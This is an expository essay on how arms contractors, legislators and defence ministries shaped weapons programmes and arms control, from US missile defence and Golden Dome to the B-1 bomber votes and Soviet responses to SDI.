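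Bush had campaigned on missile defence. Rumsfeld, now his Secretary of Defense, and John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, wanted to leave the ABM Treaty. Secretary of State Colin Powell was more willing to negotiate with Russia. Early in September 2001, Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to restrict tests that would break the treaty, but they dropped the restriction after the attacks of 11 September. On 13 December Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

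Contractors and legislators from states with missile work were on the winning side of the dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Boeing had held the main contract for a national system since 1998. The Center for Security Policy, a Washington group that campaigned hard against the treaty, got some of its money from defence companies. Alabama's senators supported missile defence work at Huntsville. Ted Stevens of Alaska, the senior Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, wanted a system that covered his state, and the first interceptors went to Fort Greely in Alaska.

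It is hard to say how much these interests mattered in Alaska, because the state is also the part of North America nearest to North Korea and lies near the path of missiles heading for the rest of the country. Stevens would have had a good reason to want interceptors there even if they had created no jobs. Contractors' influence also can't explain why 97 senators, many from states with little missile work, voted for the 1999 bill. But Bush could start building soon after he left the treaty because companies had kept their engineers and designs through the 1990s.

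### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a much larger shield in January 2025, and the Pentagon later named it Golden Dome. Trump said it would complete "the job that President Reagan started 40 years ago", as Barnes reports in *A Former 'Star Wars' Engineer Weighs In on the 'Golden Dome'*. The plan is to combine existing ground and sea interceptors with new satellites, some of which would shoot down missiles soon after launch.

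Trump first priced the system at $175 billion. In March 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, raised this to $185 billion and delayed completion by seven years, to 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May that a system meeting Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The CBO's David Mosher told a Senate subcommittee on 29 September that his office had priced a notional system because it did not have the Pentagon's design, according to MeriTalk's *Sen King* (2026). Guetlein says the trillion-dollar estimates assume a system he is not building.

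The CBO's version would have 7,800 satellites, which account for $720 billion of the cost, and could intercept about ten intercontinental missiles launched at once. These details come from ПРАЙМ's *В конгрессе оценили стоимость создания системы ПРО "Золотой купол"* (2026), a Russian state news agency's account of Mosher's testimony. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a $3.6 trillion estimate for a more ambitious shield, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute.

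Companies already have large contracts. In May 2026 the Space Force gave SpaceX a $4.16 billion contract for satellites that track aircraft and other airborne threats, and a $2.29 billion contract for a communications network in orbit. In August it announced $615 million in agreements to bring more companies into the tracking programme, according to La Nación's *Estados Unidos lo reveló en 2025* (2026). The Pentagon has also set aside $3.2 billion for prototypes of space-based interceptors (UNN's *"Trump's Golden Dome" Could Become a Trillion-Dollar Bet* (2026)).

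SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024, so the company has unusual political connections. It also launches far more satellites than any competitor and would be a strong candidate for Golden Dome work under any president. Lobbying disclosures do not settle how much these connections matter, because companies must report their total lobbying spending and the subjects they raise, but not how much they spend on each.

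Golden Dome's supporters in Congress organised early. In 2025 Senators Tim Sheehy of Montana and Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, the two states that had Safeguard's first sites, founded a caucus for it. The founders of the House caucus represent Huntsville and Colorado Springs, where much of the military's missile and space work takes place. A budget law passed that July provided about $25 billion. The money for 2027 is less secure, and the measure meant to supply it had not passed by 6 October 2026, according to a Bureaucracy Times blog post, *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026).

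At the September hearing Senator Angus King asked what exactly Golden Dome would defend and complained that most of the details were secret. People in Westchester and Reading could organise in 1968 because they knew where the missiles were going. Opponents of Golden Dome will find it harder to organise local opposition because of this secrecy, and because satellites are not near anyone's home and modern interceptors do not carry nuclear warheads.

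### Threat, party and constituency

| Programme | Dates | Stated purpose | Responsible body | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nike-Zeus | 1957–63 | Stop Soviet missiles | Army | $6.7 billion proposed in 1957 |
| Nike-X | 1963–67 | Protect cities from Soviet missiles | Army | $175 million a year still going to development in the late 1960s (TIME) |
| Sentinel | 1967–69 | Protect the country from China | Army | $861 million passed on to Safeguard in fiscal 1969 (U.S. Army Center of Military History) |
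| Safeguard | 1969–76 | Protect Minuteman silos, with some cover against China | Army | Over $30 billion at 2010 prices (Spinardi) |
| SDI | 1983–93 | Make nuclear missiles obsolete; later, blunt a Soviet strike | SDI Organization | About $30 billion in total |
| Theatre and national missile defence | 1993–2002 | Protect troops abroad; later, stop a few missiles from smaller states | Ballistic Missile Defense Organization | Roughly $3–5 billion a year |
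| Ground-based and regional defences | 2002 onwards | Stop North Korean and Iranian missiles | Missile Defense Agency | Roughly $7–12 billion a year |
| Golden Dome | 2025 onwards | Stop nearly all missiles, including Russian and Chinese ones | Pentagon office under Guetlein | $185 billion planned to 2035 |

The spending figures mix plans, annual budgets and totals in different years' prices, so they cannot be added together. An advocacy article, ZNetwork's *Missile Defense Fraud Goes Ballistic*, repeats an estimate that spending on missile defence totalled more than $400 billion between 1957 and 2021.

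The work may have come first and the reasons listed in the purposes column later. Spending after 1991 gives some support to this view. The Soviet Union had been the main target for most of thirty years, but when it collapsed, annual spending fell by only about a third from its late SDI peak. This was partly because Iraq had used short-range Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. But those attacks were a reason to build battlefield defences, and some of the money still went on research for a national defence. Part of the reason the work never stopped is probably that agencies and contractors had staff to keep.

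Contractors' interests do less to explain the decisions to deploy. Missile defence contractors were there both in 1993, when Clinton cut back the national programme, and in 2001, when Bush expanded it. In between, North Korea tested its rocket and Republicans gained power. Since Reagan, Republicans have supported missile defence almost without question, including many with no missile work in their states. Democrats have been more doubtful but seldom willing to oppose it outright. The Nation's *Star Wars II* attacked Clinton and his vice-president, Al Gore, for endangering arms reductions to keep the option of deployment open. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want a missile defence, and many have believed that they already had one. It is easier for a politician to support a shield than to explain why it might make the country less safe.

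Spinardi argued in 2010 that missile defence had come to seem workable mainly because the expected attack had shrunk from thousands of Soviet warheads to a few from North Korea or Iran. Better technology mattered less, although interceptors that hit their targets directly are a real advance on exploding nuclear warheads over one's own territory. Golden Dome gives up the advantage of planning for a small attack, since Trump wants protection against Russia and China as well.

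Safeguard lost its support when people inside the programme said that it would not do its job. Guetlein has allowed for a similar judgement, saying that he won't deploy space-based interceptors unless they prove affordable and the military can field them in large numbers. But Bell Laboratories could be frank about Safeguard because it had its telephone work to return to. Companies that have built their plans around Golden Dome would find it harder to tell the government not to buy it.

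## What votes in Congress show: the B-1 bomber and other weapons

Unlike Bell Laboratories, which wanted to be rid of Safeguard, Rockwell International was eager to build the B-1 bomber. In the 1970s it helped run a lobbying campaign that became a model for other contractors. President Carter cancelled production in 1977 anyway, but President Reagan revived it in 1981. Congress voted on the B-1 many times, as it did on missile defence, so political scientists could compare the votes of legislators whose states had the work with the votes of those whose states did not. Most of their early studies found that contracts had little effect on votes, but there are good reasons to doubt that result.

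### The campaign for the bomber

The Air Force wanted 244 B-1s to replace its ageing B-52s and fly into the Soviet Union at treetop height. By early 1976 the estimated cost had risen from $9.9 billion to $21.2 billion, an increase the Air Force blamed mostly on inflation. Support in Congress had begun to weaken before then. In August 1973 the Senate Armed Services Committee cut $100 million from the programme to show its displeasure with the management, and the next year 31 senators voted to halve the development money.

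The journalist Kotz describes in *The Chesapeake Bay Goose Hunt, the Beautiful Secretary, and Other Ways* how the Air Force and Rockwell responded. During the 1975 budget debate, officers and company lobbyists met at the Pentagon to decide who should approach each member of Congress. They kept coded tally sheets of how all 535 members had voted on the B-1 and were likely to vote next, and they concentrated on the undecided. They assigned Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee to Jack Kelly, a retired Air Force colonel who lobbied for Avco. Avco had a subcontract, potentially worth $1 billion, to build the bomber's wings in Nashville. Kotz accuses the officers of ignoring the federal law that prohibits executive-branch officials from lobbying Congress.

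Over its life, the B-1 programme gave contracts to 5,200 companies in 48 states. In POGO's *Business as Usual Building New Bomber*, Franklin Spinney, a long-standing critic of Pentagon buying, calls spreading contracts this way "political engineering". The tally sheets show that lobbyists used the subcontracts, whatever Rockwell's reasons for awarding them. Kotz also suggests that breadth became useful in the 1970s because reformers had weakened the committee chairmen, so a contractor that once needed a few powerful allies now needed the support of many ordinary members.

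The Pentagon also had a cruder guide to Congress. Its *Analysis of House Voting Records* used eight votes from 1974, including one on the B-1, to sort the House into 209 firm supporters, 95 swing members and 130 lost causes. About 71 per cent of Republicans were firm supporters, compared with 30 per cent of Democrats. The memo did not classify members by contracts. Officials who had to win these votes evidently thought that a member's voting record was a good first guide, and that persuasion would be most useful among the 95 swing members.

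The bomber's opponents also formed a national coalition, which Ragan (1979) describes in *The Pros and Cons of National Defense*, an Air Force major's thesis on the publicity surrounding the B-1. The coalition grew out of the movement against the Vietnam War and comprised 25 labour, church and environmental groups. Because these groups already existed, the coalition did not have to organise scattered taxpayers, which is usually difficult. A union of public employees bought advertisements showing how many hospitals and police officers the price of one B-1 would pay for. But the car and aerospace workers' union, which had 1.5 million members, supported the bomber.

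Rockwell's own polling suggested that the public supported the B-1 but was not very interested in it. In a national survey in August 1976, 57 per cent favoured the programme and 16 per cent opposed it. Only 23 per cent had come across anything about it in the previous two or three months, and most people either had no opinion on postponing it or were content to let their representative decide. A president who cancelled the B-1 would be going against public opinion, but few voters seemed likely to punish him for it.

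### Six votes and a revival

The Department of Defense awarded the first production contracts in December 1976, but Congress had limited spending to $87 million a month until February, which gave the incoming president a chance to stop. Carter cancelled production on 30 June 1977 and chose to put cruise missiles on the old B-52s instead. Time's *Carter's Big Decision* said that no president had ever cancelled so large a weapon so close to production, and that the Soviet Union found the cruise missile more worrying than any other American weapon. Because Carter had replaced one weapon with another, the cancellation brought little disarmament. The Air Force kept its bombers, got a new missile for them, and publicly supported the decision.

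Congress still had to remove the money. Voteview, a database of congressional votes, lists these six:

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | For–against | Voteview entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 1977 | Senate | Cut B-1 procurement | 59–36 | Senate Vote 297 |
| 19 July 1977 | Senate | Cut research by $200 million | 27–71 | Senate Vote 306 |
| 8 September 1977 | House | Accept the Senate's procurement cut | 202–199 | House Vote 484 |
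| 6 December 1977 | House | Take back $462 million from an earlier budget | 166–191 | House Vote 692 |
| 1 February 1978 | Senate | Insist on taking it back | 58–37 | Senate Vote 662 |
| 22 February 1978 | House | Take it back after all | 234–182 | House Vote 764 |

The House vote in September would have gone the other way if two members had changed sides. The House Appropriations Committee then recommended leaving the earlier money in place. President Carter complained in *Defense Appropriations Letters to the Speaker of the House* (1977) that this would force the Pentagon to build aircraft Congress had already agreed it did not need. The bomber's supporters kept that money in dispute for about five months, but by October Rockwell had already laid off more than 8,000 people and ended many subcontracts, according to GAO, Congress's auditors.

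The vote on research mattered more in the long run. At least 32 of the 59 senators who had voted to cut production did not vote the next day to cut research. When Carter signed the law taking back the money, he confirmed that research and testing would continue (Carter (1978), *Supplemental Appropriations Act, 1978 Statement on Signing H.R. 9375 Into Law*). The aircraft were therefore still flying in March 1979, when the Secretary of the Air Force invited Representative Robert Daniel to go up in one. Daniel told the House the next day that the cancellation was "a bad and potentially tragic mistake" (Congressional Record, 1979).

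Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter had said in 1977 that he might change his mind if relations with Moscow became much worse. *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate*, a 1980 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favoured a new bomber, describes members of Congress proposing alternatives to his plans. Reagan promised to build the B-1 during his campaign and ordered 100 in 1981. Many of the old suppliers returned. Vought, which had made the rear fuselage of the original aircraft, got a bigger share of the work than before and its largest subcontract yet.

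By 1986 Rockwell had 27,000 people working on the B-1 and was about to start laying them off. It asked Congress for $200 million to begin work on up to 48 more bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Scrambles to Extend Life of B-1* names three legislators who wanted to keep the production line available. John Glenn represented Ohio, where the engine housings were made, and Mike Synar's Oklahoma district was near a B-1 plant, but Duncan Hunter's California district had no jobs on either the B-1 or its rival, Northrop's secret stealth bomber. The Air Force fought the request because it feared losing the stealth bomber. Rockwell delivered the hundredth and last B-1 in 1988.

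Rockwell won in 1981 with the support of the president and the Air Force, even though much of the original workforce had gone. In 1986 it had a workforce of 27,000 but lost when both opposed it. This is only one aircraft, but it suggests that contractors and workers got what they wanted mainly when the president and the Air Force wanted it too. They helped keep the B-1 available until a more supportive president took office, although senators may have kept the research going simply as insurance against Soviet defences.

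### What the early studies found

Roll-call studies test which facts about legislators best predict their recorded votes, usually comparing party, ideology and the amount of military work in the state or district. In 1974 Robert Bernstein and William Anthony found that ideology mattered most in the Senate's votes on anti-ballistic missiles from 1968 to 1970. Richard Fleisher reached much the same conclusion in 1985 about Senate votes on the B-1, as did James Lindsay in 1990 about votes on a wider range of strategic weapons.

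In *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives*, Ray (1981) reviewed earlier studies that compared military spending in each state with senators' votes. Senators from states with a lot of military spending were slightly more likely to be hawks, but the correlations were small. Earlier tests on the House had also found little evidence of a link between military spending and hawkish voting.

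Wayman (1985), in *Arms Control and Strategic Arms Voting in the U.S. Senate*, compared the votes of senators from the same state between 1967 and 1983. These senators represent the same factories and bases, so if local contracts determined their views, the two should usually agree, and a new senator should vote much as the previous one did. Wayman found that a senator's position was a poor guide to that of the state's other senator or a predecessor. Individual senators, however, were very consistent. Those still in office at the end of the 1970s took the same side on SALT II as they had on limiting missile defences a decade earlier.

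This is strong evidence against the idea that contracts determine a senator's position, but contracts could still have had some influence. If a new aircraft plant makes both of a state's senators a little more hawkish, but one started as a firm dove and the other as a firm hawk, they will still disagree, and comparing them won't reveal the change.

More recent votes have been more partisan. In an undergraduate thesis, *In Defense of Homeland, Pork, or Ideology*, Byers (2006) analysed three Senate votes on missile defence in June 2004 using probit, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. Apart from partisanship, the clearest pattern was that Armed Services Committee members tended to support the programme. She doubted that such votes were the best place to look for the effect of contracts.

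### How ideology can hide contracts

These studies treat ideology and contracts as separate causes, which can understate the effect of contracts. Analysts often measure ideology by a legislator's votes on other issues. If years of military work have made a district's representatives more hawkish in general, the ideology score already includes some of the contracts' effect.

Imagine 200 districts, of which 100 have large defence contracts and 100 have none. Suppose that contracts lead to more hawkish representatives, either because districts elect more hawks or because representatives adapt. Hawks represent 40 of the districts without contracts and 60 of the districts with them. They vote for a new bomber 90 per cent of the time, whether or not their districts have contracts. Doves vote for it 20 per cent of the time if their districts have no contracts and 30 per cent of the time if they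 do.

| | 100 districts without contracts | 100 districts with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 40, of whom 36 vote for the bomber | 60, of whom 54 vote for it |
| Doves | 60, of whom 12 vote for it | 40, of whom 12 vote for it |
| Total votes for the bomber | 48 | 66 |

In this invented example, contracts bring the bomber 18 extra votes. An analyst who controls for ideology finds that contracts make no difference among hawks and a difference of ten percentage points among doves. The analyst therefore reports an average of five points, which is less than a third of the real effect.

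Leaving ideology out of the analysis would not solve the problem, because the same table could arise if contracts had much less influence. Conservative districts might elect hawks for reasons unrelated to contracts, and hawks might then be good at getting contracts. In that case, the 20 extra hawks would be a cause of the contracts, and the analyst's estimate of five points would be about right. A single set of votes can't show which of the two explanations is correct.

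Carsey and Rundquist (1999), in *The Reciprocal Relationship between State Defense Interest and Committee Representation in Congress*, used data on all 50 states from 1963 to 1989 to test whether a state with a seat on a defence committee later got more contracts per head, and whether a state with more contracts later became more likely to have a seat. Both were true for the House, so contracts and seats seem to have reinforced each other there. They found no such cycle in the Senate. Their results concern committee seats rather than votes, but they suggest that analysts should not assume contracts come first.

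An earlier paper, *Modeling State Representation on Defense Committees in Congress, 1959-1989* (Rundquist et al., 1997), shows how hard it is to separate the two causes. The states that dominated the committees were large and conservative, and they received the biggest shares of contracts and military payrolls. But the committees' Democrats did not come disproportionately from states with above-average contracts.

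Spreading subcontracts widely also makes their effect harder to measure. A roll-call study can detect the effect of contracts only by comparing places that have more with places that have fewer. If a contractor gives nearly every state a little work, it may gain a few votes everywhere, and the comparison will show almost nothing. A campaign as thorough as the B-1's could therefore look ineffective in the statistics even if it won votes. But a senator may really not care about a small subcontract.

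### Broader measures of economic interest

Benjamin Fordham disputes the standard view on different grounds in *Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* (2008). He argues that most researchers have counted only the benefits of supplying the military, although constituents may also have an economic stake in the policies the military supports. A region that depends on foreign trade, for example, might benefit from a policy that keeps markets open. He also points out that the effect of ideology on these votes has changed greatly over time, so an ideology score doesn't explain much by itself. He tested both ideas on major Senate votes on military resources, intervention and foreign aid from 1947 to 2000.

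Fordham's argument gives economic interests a larger role, but it gives much less support to the claim that weapons programmes create their own defenders. An exporter would want safe sea lanes even if the government had never started the B-1.

Rebecca Thorpe's argument in *The American Warfare State* is closer to that claim. She thinks a community's dependence on military work matters more than how much money it receives. A plant that a large city would hardly miss may be the main employer in a rural district, whose representative then has reason to support military spending in general. Her list of "economically reliant" districts for 2005 and 2006 includes the Alabama district containing Huntsville, with 17 defence facilities, and the Colorado Springs district, with ten. Twenty years later, the representatives of those two districts founded the House caucus for Golden Dome.

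Thorpe analysed House votes from 1993 to 1998, including 14 on attempts to cut or cancel particular programmes, such as missile defence, the Trident submarine's missiles and the F-22 fighter. The House rejected at least 13 of these attempts. The Soviet Union no longer existed, so the Soviet threat is a less convincing explanation for these votes than for those of the 1970s. But the defence budget had also fallen since the Cold War, and some members may have thought it had fallen far enough.

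### Lobbyists and campaign money

As with contracts, it is hard to separate cause from effect in lobbying. By Kotz's account, the Air Force and Rockwell built up their campaign as opposition in Congress grew. Lobbyists worked hardest where they expected opposition, so an analyst could find heavy lobbying alongside lost votes and wrongly conclude that it was useless. Donations may instead seem more effective than they are if companies give to members who already agree with them. Wayman found that donations from defence companies' political committees had a modest effect on votes in the early 1980s. He saw this as a reason for concern about the future, although his other evidence counted against a dominant military-industrial complex.

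The contest to build a later stealth bomber shows that the size of a lobbying effort may reveal little about who wins a contract or why. In July 2015 Roll Call's *Bomber Must Fly Through Enemy Airspace on Capitol Hill* (2015) judged that Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which were bidding together, had more influence in Congress than Northrop Grumman, with more subcontractors and higher spending on lobbying and campaigns. Three months later Northrop won an initial contract worth $21.4 billion. The Center for Public Integrity's *New strategic bomber contract awarded after millions dollars worth lobbying* (2015) stressed that Northrop had given money to 224 important members of Congress. Both reports can be right, but if Boeing and Lockheed had won, someone could have told the same story about their donations.

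The three companies' lobbyists competed for the contract, but they all wanted Congress to fund a bomber. That shared interest matters more for restraint than which company built the bomber. As with the C-5A, we cannot tell from who won the contract whether the companies' influence got the aircraft approved.

Retired officials such as Avco's Kelly may also help a company by knowing whom to call and what the service wants. But a retired colonel who lobbies for a bomber may have believed in bombers throughout his career, so the new job may not have changed his views. POGO's *Representatives Are Too Invested in Defense Contractors* criticises an "excessively cozy relationship" between policymakers and the industry. Such a relationship is a good reason for stricter ethics rules even if nobody can show that it changed a vote. In September 1995 the House voted 238 to 182 against barring contractors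 from using money in a defence bill for political advocacy.

### Buying a weapon and signing a treaty

Most of the best examples of local pressure concern a particular purchase. Robert Leggett, a California congressman, was one of the members of the House Armed Services Committee most eager to cut military spending, but he made an exception for a submarine being built in his district. Ray quotes him as saying he was "not about to terminate the contract and put 8,000 people out of work". Ray asked whether those jobs would also make a representative support the Pentagon on matters unrelated to the submarine. The small correlations in early studies suggest that they usually didn't, though the hidden effect of contracts on ideology makes this uncertain.

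An arms control treaty affects jobs less directly than a cut to an aircraft programme, so we should expect contracts to have less influence on how senators vote on it. A treaty may not close any plants, and the 1963 test ban came with a promise of more work for the laboratories. But if all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty, while it takes 50 to save a weapon from a cut. Even a weak influence from contracts could be enough to defeat a treaty when most of the 34 already object for other reasons.

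For the same reason, contracts can sometimes decide a vote even if ideology matters more. Party and ideology might determine nearly 400 votes in the House and leave a handful to local jobs, but that handful would be enough to change a result as close as the 202 to 199 vote on the B-1. A study of average effects could correctly find that contracts have a small influence and still miss their importance in a close vote.

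Congress does much of its work before any vote. According to the essay in Responsible Statecraft, the defence committees do most of their work with little outside scrutiny. A committee can add money to a bill without anyone later challenging the addition, and members may have to accept or reject the whole package on the floor. Lindsay tried to allow for this in his later book, *Congress and Nuclear Weapons* (1991), by studying committees as well as floor votes, with case histories of four nuclear weapons programmes. He found that Congress had gained a great deal of influence over nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and he defended its right to use that influence.

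Roll calls also miss proposals that never reach the floor. Two of the strongest cases for a constituency's influence, the Geneva Protocol in 1926 and Carter's test ban, left no ratification vote to study. Roll calls can overstate influence too. In June 1997 the House voted 216 to 209 to keep $331 million for B-2 bombers beyond the 21 already authorised. A roll-call study would count that as a victory for the bomber's defenders, but the Air Force never got any of the additional bombers.

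## Soviet defence ministries and arms control

Until 1989 the Soviet Union had no competitive elections, and its legislature approved whatever the leadership proposed. It also had no private arms companies. If weapons-makers could still obstruct restraint there, an interest group can be effective without votes, shareholders or hired lobbyists. The Soviet evidence suggests that the arms industry strongly influenced which weapons the country built but had much less power to stop a determined leader from signing a treaty.

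### Who decided

The Politburo, the small group that ran the Communist Party, made the final decisions on weapons and treaties. The branch ministries below it controlled the weapons factories and design bureaus. The Ministry of General Machine Building, for example, made missiles and spacecraft, and the Ministry of Radio Industry made radars and missile defences. A Military-Industrial Commission coordinated these ministries, and the party's Defence Industry Department supervised them. The General Staff planned for war and was the industry's closest equivalent to a customer.

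*The Big Five* (Savel'yev and Detinov, 1995) describes a separate Politburo commission, set up in 1969, that supervised arms control negotiations with the United States. The commission, known as the Big Five, brought together the Foreign Ministry, the Defence Ministry, the KGB, the Military-Industrial Commission and the party's Central Committee. Under it was a working group of officials called "the Five". Dmitri Ustinov, who chaired the commission for many years, was also the party secretary for defence industry, so he was responsible for both the arms factories and the talks on limiting what they made.

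The American defence research organisation CNA (2024) treats this arrangement as a model of how to involve every interested agency. The arrangement probably produced positions that the government could carry out, since everyone who might have sabotaged them had already agreed. But it also gave those with a stake in the weapons a say before the Politburo decided, and the diplomats were in a minority.

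Outsiders knew almost none of this at the time. Jones (1984) wrote that "we really don't know" what part the Defence Council, another senior body, played in such decisions. Savel'yev and Detinov took part from 1969 to 1991, so they could describe what Western scholars had only guessed at. But Detinov, a general, had helped to create the system, so he had some reason to present it as orderly and effective.

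### Missiles to feed the workers

For *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), Hines, a former American officer and defence analyst, interviewed Soviet generals, designers and party officials in the early 1990s. He concluded that the main cause of the Soviet arms build-up was the defence industry's wish for steady work, and that the General Staff had surprisingly little control over the weapons it received.

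Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the party's Defence Industry Department, told Hines that Aleksandr Makarov, the director of a large missile factory, visited Ustinov and asked him to take a few dozen more missiles. When Ustinov asked what he would do with them, Makarov replied, "But if you don't, how will we feed the workers?" Ustinov took the missiles, although the army didn't really need them. Congressman Leggett, who, unlike Makarov, had to face voters, had defended his submarine contract with much the same argument.

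Design bureaus also needed work. In July 1969, 50 to 60 officials and designers met near Yalta to choose between two new long-range missiles. Mikhail Yangel's carried four warheads and was better protected against attack, while Vladimir Chelomei's carried six. Brezhnev could not decide, and the Soviet Union built both. It eventually had up to 12 types of intercontinental missile in service at once. When an official named Kalashnikov proposed cutting the number to two or three, Ustinov refused because he was worried about unemployment. This resembles the follow-on imperative that Kurth found in American aerospace, although presidential elections in California and Texas also played a part in the American case.

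In 1976 Ustinov became Minister of Defence. His predecessor, Marshal Andrei Grechko, had resisted accepting weapons that were unfinished or below specification, whereas Ustinov would scold the industrialists and then accept the weapons. Ustinov also approved moving the office that ordered weapons out of the General Staff. General Makhmut Gareev said that the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy", according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

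Gareev and his fellow officers had an obvious motive for blaming the factories, because by the time they spoke the arms race had helped to ruin the country. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the interviews, was not persuaded that industry had set the size of the missile force. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the original report on the interviews, states that some witnesses were uncomfortable with tape recorders, so parts of the record come from notes or the interviewer's memory. Kataev's testimony is harder to dismiss than the generals', since he was describing his own department's waste.

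The military could sometimes refuse new weapons. Grechko stopped work on a missile launched from railway wagons, even though Ustinov wanted mobile missiles. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines that two senior industrial officials had approved his design for a system that would fire missiles automatically if the leadership were dead, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it. Other interviewees said that the automatic trigger did enter service, so the recollections conflict on a basic fact.

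The Soviet Union bought too many missiles, but it still signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, when Brezhnev was in reasonable health. Grigorii Kornienko, a former deputy foreign minister, gave most of the credit for stopping a nationwide missile defence to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, whose technical judgement Brezhnev trusted completely. Sokov (2019) recalls in *US-Soviet Arms Control During Détente* that in 1974 Brezhnev confronted his own military over the framework for SALT II and went ahead with it. The industry could accept a treaty more easily if its laboratories stayed open, and the ABM Treaty allowed missile defence research, which Sokov notes the Soviet Union continued on a significant scale.

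### A Soviet Star Wars

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) alarmed the Soviet leadership, but the defence industry welcomed it. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructs what followed, using official papers and notes that Kataev kept from those years.

The industry already had weapons projects that needed money. One was Skif, a space-based laser for destroying satellites, which designers had begun in 1976. By 1984 it had produced no hardware, because nobody had a suitable laser. That year the government approved a demonstration version. Podvig found no direct evidence that SDI caused the decision, and thinks a likelier reason is that a new heavy rocket, Energiya, was nearing completion. But SDI had made it easier to ask for such projects. In November 1984, two weeks after the United States had tested an anti-satellite rocket launched from a fighter aircraft for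 the second time, the government also approved Kontakt, a similar weapon. Kontakt's designers simply argued that they should have what the Americans had.

Soviet experts doubted that SDI would work. The Military-Industrial Commission asked a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess lasers and particle beams, and the group concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototype weapons before about 2000. The industry continued despite these doubts, and internal reports also recommended further research, which may have helped the ministries justify what they wanted. Some political and military leaders worried that new missile defences would make nuclear war more likely, but they had no alternative plan, and the industry did not normally consider such questions when it planned weapons.

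On 15 July 1985, four months after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, the party and government approved two large programmes:

| | D-20 | SK-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry in charge | Radio Industry | General Machine Building |
| Main purpose | Missile defence from the ground | Missile defence from space, and weapons against satellites |
| Older projects included | The new Moscow defence system, A-135, and its planned successor | Skif; Kaskad, a set of space-based interceptors |
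| New or upgraded projects | Sambo, which would fire metal rods at warheads just above a missile silo | Kamin, a space mine; Naryad-V, a satellite-killer launched from a missile silo |

The officials wanted the technology for a national defence ready by 1995 in case they needed it, but they did not commit themselves to deploying one. SK-1000 also included nearly every Soviet rocket and satellite project then under way, even the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the ministry probably added these projects to the anti-SDI programme to secure funding for them.

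This is good evidence that a constituency can use a foreign threat to get money for projects it already wanted. But Soviet leaders had their own reasons to approve the plan. US officials were openly discussing whether to stop observing the SALT II limits, and Soviet leaders thought arms control as a whole was collapsing.

### How Gorbachev reached a treaty anyway

In the same month, Gorbachev told his senior officers that the party ran the military and that they would have to conserve resources. *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), an American analysis, reported that he also ended the military's monopoly on arms control expertise. He listened more to civilian advisers and set up a new group in the Central Committee, under a senior military expert, to check the military's advice. Eisenhower had done something similar when he enlarged his science committee.

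The industry's position then changed quickly, as the history of the Skif laser platform shows. In 1985 the government ordered the designers to hurry a mock-up into orbit. By the time it was ready, Gorbachev had argued at the Reykjavik summit for keeping space weapons in the laboratory, and a Soviet laser platform would have embarrassed him. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment, and on 15 May a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. By September all work on its successor had stopped.

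D-20 also lost momentum. The ABM Treaty allowed the Moscow system, and work on it continued, but military studies in 1987 projected that such defences would achieve much less than their supporters had promised in 1985. Arms control also reduced the need for them. Planners had wanted A-135 to stop up to 35 of the American Pershing II missiles based in West Germany, and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles would eliminate all the Pershings.

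The industry did get new work on countermeasures. Two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for ways to overcome an American missile defence instead of copying it, and in the summer of 1987 it approved two programmes. Protivodeystviye would help missiles get through with faster engines, rotating bodies and better decoys, and Kontseptsiya-R would attack American satellites. By Soviet estimates, Kontseptsiya-R cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000. Podvig argues that these plans gave the leadership the confidence to reduce its missiles while SDI continued.

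That argument is less certain for the intermediate-range treaty because of the timing. On 28 February 1987, five months before the Defence Council received the finished countermeasure plans, Gorbachev announced that he would settle the question of missiles in Europe separately from SDI. Work on the plans had already begun, so he may have known roughly what they would offer. But his wish for an agreement and his control over appointments probably mattered more.

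The countermeasures look like a side payment, since the ministries got cheaper work in place of the grander programmes, but there is no sign that anyone bargained over them. One project fits the pattern Kurth described. The design bureau NPO Mashinostroyeniya was the only Soviet missile bureau with no intercontinental missile in development until February 1987, when it got Albatros. The government cancelled the missile in 1989, but the bureau kept the gliding warhead. Russia tested the warhead again in 2004, this time as a response to a different American missile defence.

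The clearest case of obstruction concerned a small weapon, an improved anti-satellite system called IS-MU. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to end the programme to strengthen the Soviet position in negotiations. The defence industry replied that the country might need the system against American defences, or could trade it away later. The industry won, and IS-MU entered service in April 1991. The military retired it in August 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

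### Biopreparat: growth under a ban

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The treaty banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. The next year the leadership created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products but secretly developed weapons. Its deputy director, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992 and later said that it had employed more than 30,000 people.

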